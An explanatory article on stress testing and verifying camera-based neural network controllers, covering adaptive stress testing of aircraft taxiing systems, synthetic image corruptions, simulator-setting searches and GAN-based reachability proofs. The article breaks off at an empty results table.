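# Stress testing image-based AI systems with realistic generated inputs

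## What is stress testing, and what does it search for?

Stress testing a machine or program means searching for the conditions under which it fails. Engineers use it where failures are rare but serious, such as in aircraft collision avoidance software and self-driving cars. They do most of this testing in simulation because real trials of an unfinished system can be dangerous. Researchers have since applied the method to systems that steer or make decisions from camera images. Testing these systems requires realistic images, which generative models can supply by producing artificial photographs and video.

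Formal verification can sometimes prove that a system never fails, but it needs a full mathematical description of the system. It also often has difficulty scaling to large problems, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). The alternative is to treat the system as a black box, which means giving it inputs and observing what it does without knowing how it works inside. This is usually the only option for a neural network with millions of parameters. A black-box search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, although confidence grows with the number of runs.

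### The parts of a test

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk as a pedestrian starts to cross. The car is 35 metres away and moving at 11.2 metres per second. Its driving policy is the system under test. A disturbance, written x, is anything the tester varies to provoke a failure. Here the disturbances are the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, but in other tests a disturbance might be the weather. When a test runs over many time steps, x stands for the whole sequence of disturbances.

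The disturbance model p(x) is a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance is when the system is in use. Testers build it from expert judgement or recorded data, and it usually makes small sensor errors more likely than large ones. Any claim that one failure is more likely than another depends on p(x) being accurate.

The simulator, f, contains both the system under test and its surroundings. It takes a disturbance, x, and returns the resulting history of states, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian at each step. All the randomness in the simulation comes from x, so the same x always produces the same run.

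The last element is the robustness score, which measures how far a run stayed from failure. At the crosswalk, it could be the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. A run counts as a failure when ρ(f(x)) ≤ r, where ρ is the score and r is the failure threshold. Requirements with several conditions can also have a score. For example, aviation authorities define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The score at any moment is then the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the score of the run is the lowest value reached. Two aircraft 700 feet apart horizontally and 40 feet apart vertically score 200, which is safe.

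A score lets the search compare two safe runs and continue from the one that came closer to failing, whereas a yes-or-no result would not distinguish between them. Corso and colleagues warn that such scores can still be hard to minimise, because they are not always smooth and because quantities with large numerical values can dominate the others.

### Three goals

Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system break a stated requirement. It is useful for finding bugs, but the failures it finds may be extremely unlikely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that in many domains a search can almost always force a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. An engineer learns little about the driving policy from such a crash.

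A second goal is therefore to find the most likely failure, the x with the highest p(x) among all those that fail. Koren and colleagues give two reasons for wanting it. It exposes a way of failing that engineers can repair, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But the bound applies to each failure separately, so many slightly less likely failures could together still be common.

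The third goal is to sample the whole failure distribution, which is the disturbance model restricted to the disturbances that cause failure:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P(failure) if ρ(f(x)) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise.

Samples from the failure distribution show the different ways a system fails, in the proportions in which they would occur. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) argues for this goal because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and miss the others. The denominator, P(failure), is the overall probability that the system fails. Some accounts, including the survey by Corso and colleagues and Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, list estimating this probability as the third task instead. The difference matters in practice because sampled failures show what failures look like, but not how often to expect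 one unless P(failure) is also known.

### An example small enough to calculate

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem with two independent disturbances, x0 and x1. Each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The robustness score is 3 minus the smaller of |x0| and x1, and the threshold is zero, so the system fails when |x0| and x1 are both at least 3. On a graph with x0 on the horizontal axis, the failures lie in the top left and top right corners.

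| Disturbance (x0, x1) | Robustness score | Log of p(x) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | −1.84 | safe |
| (3, 2) | 1 | −8.34 | safe |
| (3, 3) | 0 | −10.84 | failure |
| (5, 4) | −1 | −22.34 | failure |

A falsification method could return (5, 4) and stop there. The most likely failures are (3, 3) and its mirror image (−3, 3), where the probability density is almost 100,000 times higher than at (5, 4). An algorithm that reports a single most likely failure will return one of these corners and miss the other. The failure distribution covers both, with half of its weight near each. A typical failure lies slightly beyond the corner, at about 3.28 from zero on each axis.

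The probability that |x0| is at least 3 is 0.0027, and the probability that x1 is at least 3 is 0.00135, so the probability of a failure by chance is their product, about 3.6 in a million. (Delecki and colleagues report 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly ten times what their own definition implies.) Random testing (Monte Carlo sampling) therefore needs about 274,000 runs per failure on average, and a tester who stops after that many has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Estimating the probability to within about 10 per cent takes around a hundred failures, or 27 million runs.

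A computer can do this quickly for two random numbers, but it is far too slow for a flight simulator that must draw a picture at every step. One remedy is importance sampling. The tester draws disturbances from another distribution q(x), under which failures are common, then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change in distribution. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino) combines importance sampling with a learned search for failures.

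### Adaptive stress testing

The best-known method for the second goal comes from aviation. In the early 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near-collisions were rare in simulation, and the developers wanted to know how they still happened. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues framed this question as a game against the system in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

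Adaptive stress testing, or AST, relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. Usually the program controls the vehicle. In AST it controls the vehicle's surroundings and does best when the vehicle fails. At each turn it picks a disturbance, the system under test responds in its normal way, and the simulation moves on by one step. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, who applied the method to runway images, list four functions that the simulator has to offer:

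- Initialize loads a starting state.
- Step applies one disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step.
- IsTerminal reports whether the run is over.
- IsFailure reports whether the current state is a failure.

AST papers write a for the disturbance at a single step. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product p(a₀) × p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ₋₁). AST looks for the sequence that makes this product as large as possible and still ends in failure. The reward has three cases:

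- zero when the run reaches a failure;
- log p(a) for each ordinary step along the way;
- −α − β × (distance from failure) when the run ends without one, where α and β are large constants.

The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while likelihoods multiply. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the most likely sequence has the highest total reward. In the two-variable problem, x0 is chosen first and x1 second. A run to (3, 3) scores −10.84 and a run to (5, 4) scores −22.34, so the likelier failure ranks higher. But a harmless run to (0, 0) scores −1.84 before any penalty, which is higher than both. The penalty must exceed 20.5 for both failures to rank above the harmless run.

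The 2015 version used an infinite penalty, which enforces the rule but penalizes a near miss as heavily as a miss by several miles. In later versions, the penalty grows with the distance from failure, so the learner gets a signal when it is moving closer to one.

The ACAS X prototype was difficult to search because it was a compiled program with hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore had the learner choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

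By 2018 Lee and colleagues had searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the model allows for a pilot to react to the first alert. One aircraft then began climbing from below the other, and they came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. Lee and colleagues note that in the other 82 encounters, either no near collision was reachable from the starting positions or the search missed it.

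The 18 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the learner chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause a collision. Across almost six million simulated encounters without such an adversary, a later version of the system had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The method is also limited by its need for accurate models of everyone in the scene, and it can settle on a failure that is the most likely only among similar failures, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

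### Single images and closed loops

There are two quite different kinds of test for systems that read images. In a single-image test, the tester shows the system one picture and compares its answer with the correct one. Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns a single-image property called local robustness, which means that the output stays within ε of its original value if no pixel changes by more than a small amount δ.

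In a closed loop, the system's actions change what it sees next. When a camera-guided aircraft turns slightly left, for example, it takes its next picture from a slightly different place. Julian and colleagues argue that robustness on individual images does not determine whether such a system is safe. A controller can badly misjudge one picture without causing harm, because the next picture lets it correct the mistake. It can also stay within tolerance on every picture and still leave the taxiway if the small errors all push the same way.

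Closed-loop tests are also more work for the tester, who has to produce a new image at every step showing the view from wherever the system has ended up. A folder of photographs is enough for testing on one image at a time.

### Models that generate images

A generator is a trained model that produces images or video. Many generators start from a list of numbers, called latent variables, that determine the output. A tester can search over these numbers instead of pixels.

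A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The first turns latent variables into images, and the second classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer reliably distinguish the two kinds of image.

A variational autoencoder also has two networks, but they work in sequence. An encoder compresses each training image into a small set of latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training also keeps the latent variables close to a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, so the decoder can turn new values drawn from that distribution into new images.

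To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add random noise to images until it hides them. The model learns to reverse this process, so it can start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until a new image appears. The same procedure works on other kinds of data, and Delecki and colleagues use it to generate the disturbances themselves.

In prompt-based image editing, a model, often a diffusion model, takes a photograph and a written instruction, such as "make it rain". It returns the photograph with that change and ideally no others.

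A world model predicts the next observations from past ones and the system's actions. If the system steers left, for example, the predicted video should show the view turning left. Because its predictions depend on the system's actions, a world model can replace the simulator in a closed-loop test. Each predicted frame feeds into the next prediction, so small mistakes can grow over a long run.

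## Why does the search break down when the input is an image?

In the crosswalk test, the disturbance at each step was only a few numbers. When the system reads a camera image, a disturbance can be a change to any combination of pixels. There are too many possible images to search, and nobody knows how to write down p(x) for them.

### The number of images and their likelihood

A grey image 8 pixels high and 16 pixels wide has 128 pixels. If each pixel can take only two values, there are 2¹²⁸ possible versions of the image, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. A closed-loop run of 20 such images has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible versions.

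Random sampling does not solve this problem, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel. Suppose a controller adds up its 128 pixels, using weights of equal size but differing signs, and let one unit be the change in output when one pixel moves by δ. If every pixel moves by δ in the most harmful direction, the output changes by 128 units. If every pixel moves by a random amount between −δ and δ, the output typically changes by six or seven units. The best of 5,000 random attempts reaches about 24 units, less than a fifth of the worst case.

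The likelihood problem would remain even on an infinitely fast computer. The simplest disturbance model for images is independent noise, in which each pixel changes by a random amount, independently of its neighbours. This is a fair description of the electronic noise in a camera sensor, but not of most other things that can go wrong with a view of a runway. A shadow, for example, darkens many neighbouring pixels together. If it covers 1,000 pixels and darkens each by three standard deviations, the model makes it about 10¹⁹⁵⁴ times less likely than the unchanged image, even though shadows are common on sunny afternoons. The model assigns practically no likelihood to puddles and skid marks for the same reason.

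Allowing larger pixel changes lets the search include shadows, but it also lets in many meaningless images. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time image also includes images no camera can produce. A tester who searches that set is likely to find failures on images that resemble television static.

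Shadows, puddles and nightfall are semantic changes, the kind a person would describe in words. Pixel noise is easy to define mathematically but covers very few such changes. Images also make it hard to prove that a camera-based controller is safe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) lists two obstacles: no formula turns the state of a complex scene into an image, and the size of the image makes any bound on the system's future states too loose.

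### An aircraft on a taxiway

Adaptive stress testing had only dealt with small numbers of disturbances until 2020, when Julian and colleagues applied it to a camera-guided aircraft. They ran the test in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic graphics, where a Cessna 208B taxied at 5 metres per second at Grant County International Airport. A camera on its right wing took one picture per second, and a neural network used each picture to set the rudder and keep the aircraft near the centreline.

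Julian and colleagues dealt with the size of the images partly by shrinking them. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each 200 × 360 pixel colour image from the camera, converted the rest to grey and divided it into 128 square boxes of 256 pixels each. The average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box became one pixel of a new 8 × 16 image. Finally, they shifted all the values so that their average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which helps the network handle different lighting.

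This procedure preserves painted lines because they are bright. It also hides many dark marks. For example, a narrow skid mark on bare asphalt barely changes the 16 brightest pixels in its box.

The network that reads these images is tiny, with 32 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. It still worked well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and never much more than a metre away.

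The remaining problem was how to choose 128 pixel changes at every step. For this they used Marabou, a program that checks properties of neural networks. Given values for δ and ε, Marabou either finds noise that changes each pixel by at most δ and moves the rudder command by at least ε, or proves that no such noise exists. They repeated this check with different values of ε, ten at a time, to narrow down the largest rudder change that noise of size δ could cause.

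The search therefore chooses a single number, δ, at each step instead of pixel values. The sign of δ determines whether the noise should push the rudder command up or down, and Marabou computes the noise. In the simplest version, the only options are full strength in either direction, which leaves about two million possible sequences over 21 steps. The drawback is that the search considers only the most harmful noise of each size and direction.

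Julian and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the sequence. Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching record of the sequences tried so far and spends more time on the promising branches. Deep Q-learning trains a second neural network to estimate how useful each disturbance will be in any given state. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft got more than 10 metres from the centreline, and it ended without one once the aircraft had gone 200 metres down the taxiway. These are some of the results from tree search:

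| Largest δ allowed | Options per step | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 2 | no failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 2 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | 2 | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 2 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 0.035 | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |

The threshold, between 0.027 and 0.028, is about seven of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. At 0.040, the search only has to push the aircraft left at every step. At 0.035, a constant push is too weak, so the search first steers the aircraft right, then sharply left and off the taxiway. With six options per step, the aircraft swings back and forth across the centreline, going further each time.

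Julian and colleagues also replaced Marabou with random noise. At each step they drew 5,000 random perturbations, which took about as long as running Marabou, and kept the one that changed the output most. With δ at 0.035, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline. A tester relying on random noise would have concluded that the controller was safe at a noise level where Marabou could find perturbations that drove the aircraft off the taxiway.

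Tree search took one to six hours and covered a single starting position. Deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours, but it learned a policy that works from any starting position. Deep Q-learning did worse than tree search with two options per step (−197 against −148) but better with six (−167 against −250).

The failures suggested two weaknesses in the controller. When Julian and colleagues converted the noisy 8 × 16 images back into full-sized ones, the noise had darkened the lines along the taxiway edges until they were hard to make out. Many full-sized images shrink to the same small one, so this reconstruction is only one possibility. They also noticed that the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the same amount of noise had a much larger effect on the rudder. They checked this by replaying the attack from different points along the taxiway, and the aircraft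 reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes.

An engineer can use both findings, since real paint fades and real centrelines have gaps. But the search returned only a sequence of noise patterns, so people had to work out these explanations from the images.

### What the likelihood score measures

Adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure, so a good deal depends on how it scores likelihood. Julian and colleagues gave each disturbance the density of a bell curve centred on zero and evaluated at δ, the size of the largest pixel change. Their published figures fit a standard deviation of 0.01 exactly (the value is inferred from the results). Each step then costs

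δ² / (2 × 0.01²) + 0.92,

and the log-likelihood of a run is minus the sum of these costs. At δ = 0.040 a step costs 8 + 0.92 = 8.92, so 11 steps score −98. At δ = 0.035 a step costs 6.125 + 0.92, or about 7.04, and 21 steps score −148. The stronger noise therefore produces the "likelier" failure, because it needs only about half as many steps.

The formula also shows that the search sometimes missed a higher-scoring sequence. With three, four or six options per step, it could still choose full-strength disturbances in either direction, so it could have found the 21-step sequence that scored −148. Tree search instead returned sequences of 35 to 46 steps, scoring between −214 and −250. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the many weak disturbances that the search now had to consider, few of which lead to failure.

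A more basic flaw is that the score depends only on the size of the noise, not on the image it produces. Changing one pixel by 0.035 carries a penalty of 7.04, and so does changing all 128 pixels by 0.035 in a carefully arranged pattern. If the pixels really varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the penalty for the arranged pattern would be 128 times as large, about 902. Marabou finds the most harmful pattern of a given size, and the score does not reflect how rarely a camera would produce it.

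The score also makes ordinary events look impossible. A shadow that darkens part of the image by 0.3 would incur a penalty of about 451 in a single step, three times the total for the entire 21-step failure. The search could not have tried such a shadow anyway, because δ was capped at 0.040.

So the "most likely failure" in this experiment is the one that needs the least noise over the fewest steps. This is a reasonable way to compare two controllers on the same taxiway, but it does not measure how often either would leave the taxiway. Julian and colleagues recognised the limits of pixel noise and suggested large skid marks and reflective puddles as future disturbances. The distribution of a generator's latent variables is another candidate for p(x), although it is hard to say what "likely" means for a generated image.

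*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) searches for image changes that disrupt a robot's controller across many scenes instead of only one, and focuses on the parts of the image that consistently influence the controller's output. This makes a test less likely to exploit a quirk of a single picture.

### Noise, blur and synthetic fog

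Many testers skip the search and apply a fixed list of hand-made effects, such as blur, added noise or a white haze that imitates fog. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 kinds of effect from earlier research and tested 32. They removed the others mostly because the results were no longer valid driving images, since a rotation, for instance, can turn the road upside down. They also excluded two kinds of generative model. One worked only on scenes like those in its training data, and the other added exaggerated textures and colours.

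They set the strength of each effect by eye, increasing it until they could no longer understand the scene and then lowering it again. This gives a rough guarantee that a person could still drive from the altered image, but it doesn't measure how often a car would encounter similar conditions.

Their main driving test used DAVE-2, a network that steers and controls the throttle from camera images. It drove ten simulated roads at five strengths of each effect, in two simulators called Udacity and Donkey Car, and without any effects it completed every road in both. The results depended heavily on the simulator:

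| Effect | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 96% | 100% |
| Synthetic fog | 54% | 90% |
| Synthetic snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Udacity includes wheel friction when it simulates a car's movement and Donkey Car does not. Each simulator also had its own trained version of DAVE-2. If the same fog is a serious hazard in one simulator and a minor one in the other, neither figure is strong evidence of how a real car would perform in real fog.

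The effects also ranked differently on a second task, in which a network called SegFormer labels every pixel of a street scene as road, vehicle and so on. Impulse noise did some of the worst damage there, cutting the average overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0.66 to 0.41, but it hardly affected the driving. Synthetic snow did the reverse. The comparison is loose because the two tasks used different networks, but a general reason for such mismatches is that an image disturbance can change what a car does without making it less safe. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) gives the example of a car passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right, which can be equally safe.

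Unrealistic effects can still be useful for training. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 on altered images, its success rate rose from 14 to 57 per cent in simulated fog and from 42 to 78 per cent in simulated rain. They conclude that training on even "arguably non-realistic" perturbations helps the model handle more natural ones. But the retraining also included new roads, and success in clear weather rose from 64 to 78 per cent, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the altered images.

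In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether hand-made effects can stand in for real weather. They scored a range of models that label street scenes twice, once on photographs with synthetic effects and once on photographs taken in real fog, snow, rain and darkness. If the synthetic effects are a good substitute, models that do well on one set should do well on the other.

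| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 effects | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average is good enough for ranking models by overall robustness. Results for individual conditions are erratic. For example, synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. The correlations also concern whole models, so they do not show that a model that fails on one synthetic snow image would fail on the same street in real snow.

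The synthetic snow looked quite unlike real snow to a human observer, yet it had the strongest correlation. Ghalan and colleagues had the opposite problem with fog. A standard physical formula matched a driving simulator's fog images fairly well (it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the road area), but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A test image can look right to a person and still give a misleading result, so testers have to check how the system responds as well as how the image looks.

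### Searching a simulator's settings

Ghalan and colleagues abandoned the fog formula and took their images straight from the simulator, CARLA. At each point on a route they rendered one clear picture and one in fog, at night or in low sun, from exactly the same camera position. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

As in the taxiing experiment, one number, s, controls the whole image. It moves the image along a line between two rendered scenes, whereas δ in the taxiing experiment set the size of an otherwise arbitrary pattern. A verification program can compute limits on the steering for every value of s at once, and it handled networks with up to about 102,000 ReLUs. The method found a network whose worst response came at an intermediate value of s, which testing only the two end scenes would have missed.

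Blending a daytime picture with a night-time one does not reproduce dusk, so some of the intermediate images may never occur. Ghalan and colleagues also had to leave out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed pictures cannot represent.

Other testers search only the simulator's settings and let it draw every image. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that performs the same kind of taxiing task in X-Plane. They varied six settings: the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day.

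This makes both obstacles much smaller. Six numbers are few enough to search, and a person can write down a plausible distribution for each. For example, Fremont and colleagues sampled the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm and left out rain in two-thirds of the runs. X-Plane turns the settings into an image, so the shadows, clouds and painted lines are at least consistent with one another.

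Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs began well off to one side, Fremont and colleagues gave TaxiNet ten seconds to get within that distance. It met the requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The testers chose conditions that included starting up to 8 metres from the centreline and 30 degrees off course, so these rates are not estimates for normal taxiing.

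Plotting the results against each setting showed when and where TaxiNet failed. It did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. Its performance was also erratic on cloudless afternoons, which was harder to explain because the images were bright and clear.

Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture during those hours. They reran the afternoon tests with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. The simulator calculates shadows from the sun's position, so the shadow appeared even though nobody had made it a setting. A search over simulator settings can therefore reveal causes that the testers did not think of, provided the simulator models them.

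They also reran the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network and not the steering rule. Retraining the network on images from across the same range of settings raised the success rate to 82 per cent. A version trained with extra images of the start of the runway and the crossing reached 86 per cent.

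With this approach, someone has to choose the settings, and each additional one makes the search larger. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) measured this growth in CARLA by painting black lines on the road, which they liken to skid marks. Searching a coarse grid of positions and angles for a single line takes about 375 runs. Two parallel lines need 1,440 runs because the gap between them can also vary. If the two lines can have different angles, the number rises to 12,960.

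Boloor and colleagues estimate that the largest search would take about 45 days on one graphics processor, although at their stated 20 to 40 seconds per run it would take three to six days. Either way, the work grows steeply. The last setting multiplied it by nine, and two more like it would bring the total to about a million runs, which would take roughly a year at 30 seconds each.

They made the search more efficient with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next. In 1,000 runs, it found more successful attacks than a grid or random search. The result depended heavily on the score that guided the search. On right turns, 95 per cent of the guided runs caused a collision when the search maximised the change in steering from a normal drive, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when it used the sum of the steering angles.

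A better search does not help with anything the testers left out. Fremont and colleagues first included a tyre mark on the runway, which they had to draw with a custom add-on for X-Plane, but dropped it when it had almost no effect on TaxiNet. To include worn paint or a patch of new asphalt, someone would have had to think of it, model it and decide how it could vary. A generator can instead learn from recorded images how a scene varies. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a GAN trained on X-Plane images to replace the camera in the taxiing task, with two latent variables for the variation at a fixed position.

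## Can a generative model make an image-based controller small enough to check?

Replacing the camera with a generator shrinks the problem because most of the camera image depends on where the aircraft is. In the taxiing task, the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline determine where the painted lines appear in the image. Developers therefore train the generator on images labelled with the aircraft's state, s, so that it learns to produce an image for any state. A few latent variables, z, cover whatever else can change at that state, such as whether the camera is beside a painted dash or a gap. The generator is a function g(s, z) that outputs an image.

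The next step is to connect the generator's output to the input of the controller, π. The result is a single network, π(g(s, z)), that takes in a few numbers and returns a steering command. The image is now an inner layer of this network, so the tester never has to choose pixel values. For a 20-step run of the taxiing task, this replaces 2,560 pixel values with 40 latent values, two per step, plus the starting state.

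Testers can use the joined network to search for failures or to prove that there are none. Either way, the result covers only images that the generator can produce.

### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, built such a network for the controller that Julian and colleagues had attacked with pixel noise. They collected 10,000 images in X-Plane from a 200-metre stretch of runway, at random positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. They shrank the images to 8 × 16 grey pixels and trained a GAN with four inputs: the distance from the centreline (p), the heading error (θ) and two latent variables between −1 and 1.

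The controller estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. Its motion over a time step Δt follows two equations, where v is the speed (5 metres per second) and L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres):

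p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The proof uses reachability analysis, which calculates the reachable set, meaning all the states a system can get to within a given number of steps. Katz and colleagues did this in four stages:

1. They divided the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, a verification program calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce, over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
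3. The equations of motion turned these limits into a rectangle containing every state the aircraft could be in one step later.
4. Every cell that the rectangle touched counted as reachable, and the process started again from those cells.

The result is an over-approximation, a set that includes every state the aircraft can reach and usually some that it cannot. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive, because rounding may have added the unsafe states.

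Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges, which are 10 metres either side of the centreline, and its heading error is reasonably small. Most of the inconclusive cells had the aircraft near an edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. They also tracked the reachable set from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The set shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that small region from then on.

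Unlike a set of simulated runs, the proof covers every starting state in the region and every sequence of latent variables. Because the latent variables can change freely from one step to the next, these include sequences that no real runway would produce, such as one in which a dash keeps vanishing and reappearing. Including them makes safety harder to prove but does not weaken a successful proof.

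The proof is also compatible with the failures that Julian and colleagues found, because the generator was not trained to produce their noise patterns. The training images came from one short stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover hazards like the afternoon shadow and the runway crossing that disrupted TaxiNet.

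### When the generator leaves images out

Verification programs work best on small, simple networks, so Katz and colleagues first trained a large convolutional GAN and then trained a smaller generator to replace it. Even the smaller generator had four layers of 256 units, while the controller had 32 units, so the generator made up most of the network that the program had to analyse.

They tried two ways of training the small generator. Training it as a GAN led to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images that pass as real. The small generator appeared to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have covered a runway without visible dashes, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the omission.

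The other way was to train the small generator to copy the large one's images pixel by pixel, with a small extra reward for images that looked real. This version drew both dashes and gaps, and Katz and colleagues used it for the proof.

The researchers' first verification results showed that images often contained artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This keeps 64 per cent of the original square of latent values. The cut was reasonable, since an engineer learns little about the runway from a failure caused by an artefact. But they made it after seeing the results, and it could remove real scenes along with the artefacts.

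To check for missing scenes, they measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training image. For an image oᵢ taken at state sᵢ, the distance to the nearest generated image is

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − g(sᵢ, z)‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning a single pixel from black to white, although the difference usually spreads over the whole image. Recall is the fraction of images whose distance is below a chosen limit. Katz and colleagues found each minimum with verification software, so the distances do not depend on a lucky search.

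The measure distinguished the two generators. The worst match from the copying generator had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the worst match from the collapsed generator was missing large parts of a dash. Cutting the latent range to ±0.8 had little effect on recall.

Recall has two weaknesses here. Katz and colleagues calculated it on their training images, so it doesn't measure how well the generator would match new ones. It also ignores generated images that resemble nothing real. Such images make a safety proof harder but don't invalidate it. In a search for failures, they cause false alarms, so a generator that is good enough for one purpose may be unsuitable for the other.

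### How the reachable set grows too large

Over-approximation can make a safe controller impossible to verify. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) traced the over-approximation in Katz's method to two sources.

One overestimate arises within a single step. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre either side of a line, and its controller always corrects half of the error. After one step, it must be within half a metre. Katz's method calculates the range of positions (−1 to 1) and the range of corrections (−0.5 to 0.5) separately, without tracking which correction belongs to which position. Combining the extremes gives −1.5 to 1.5, so the range appears to grow when it has halved.

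The other source is the rounding to whole cells after every step. If a vehicle moves a tenth of a cell, the whole neighbouring cell counts as reachable. The next step can start from the far side of that neighbour and reach the cell beyond. After ten steps, the reachable set has advanced ten cells while the vehicle has moved one.

Cai and colleagues reduced the first error through composition, which means analysing the generator, controller and equations of motion together. They first added the equations as a final layer of the network, but the verification program's rough early estimate of the tangent was infinite. They then used a slower, exact analysis of the network that records which inputs lead to which outputs. They reduced the second error through unrolling, which means chaining two or more steps into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. Each extra step adds another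 copy of the generator and controller, and new latent variables.

They tested both changes on the taxiing task, using the same grid of 16,384 cells:

| Method | Reachable cells after 2 steps, from one cell | Reachable cells at convergence | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
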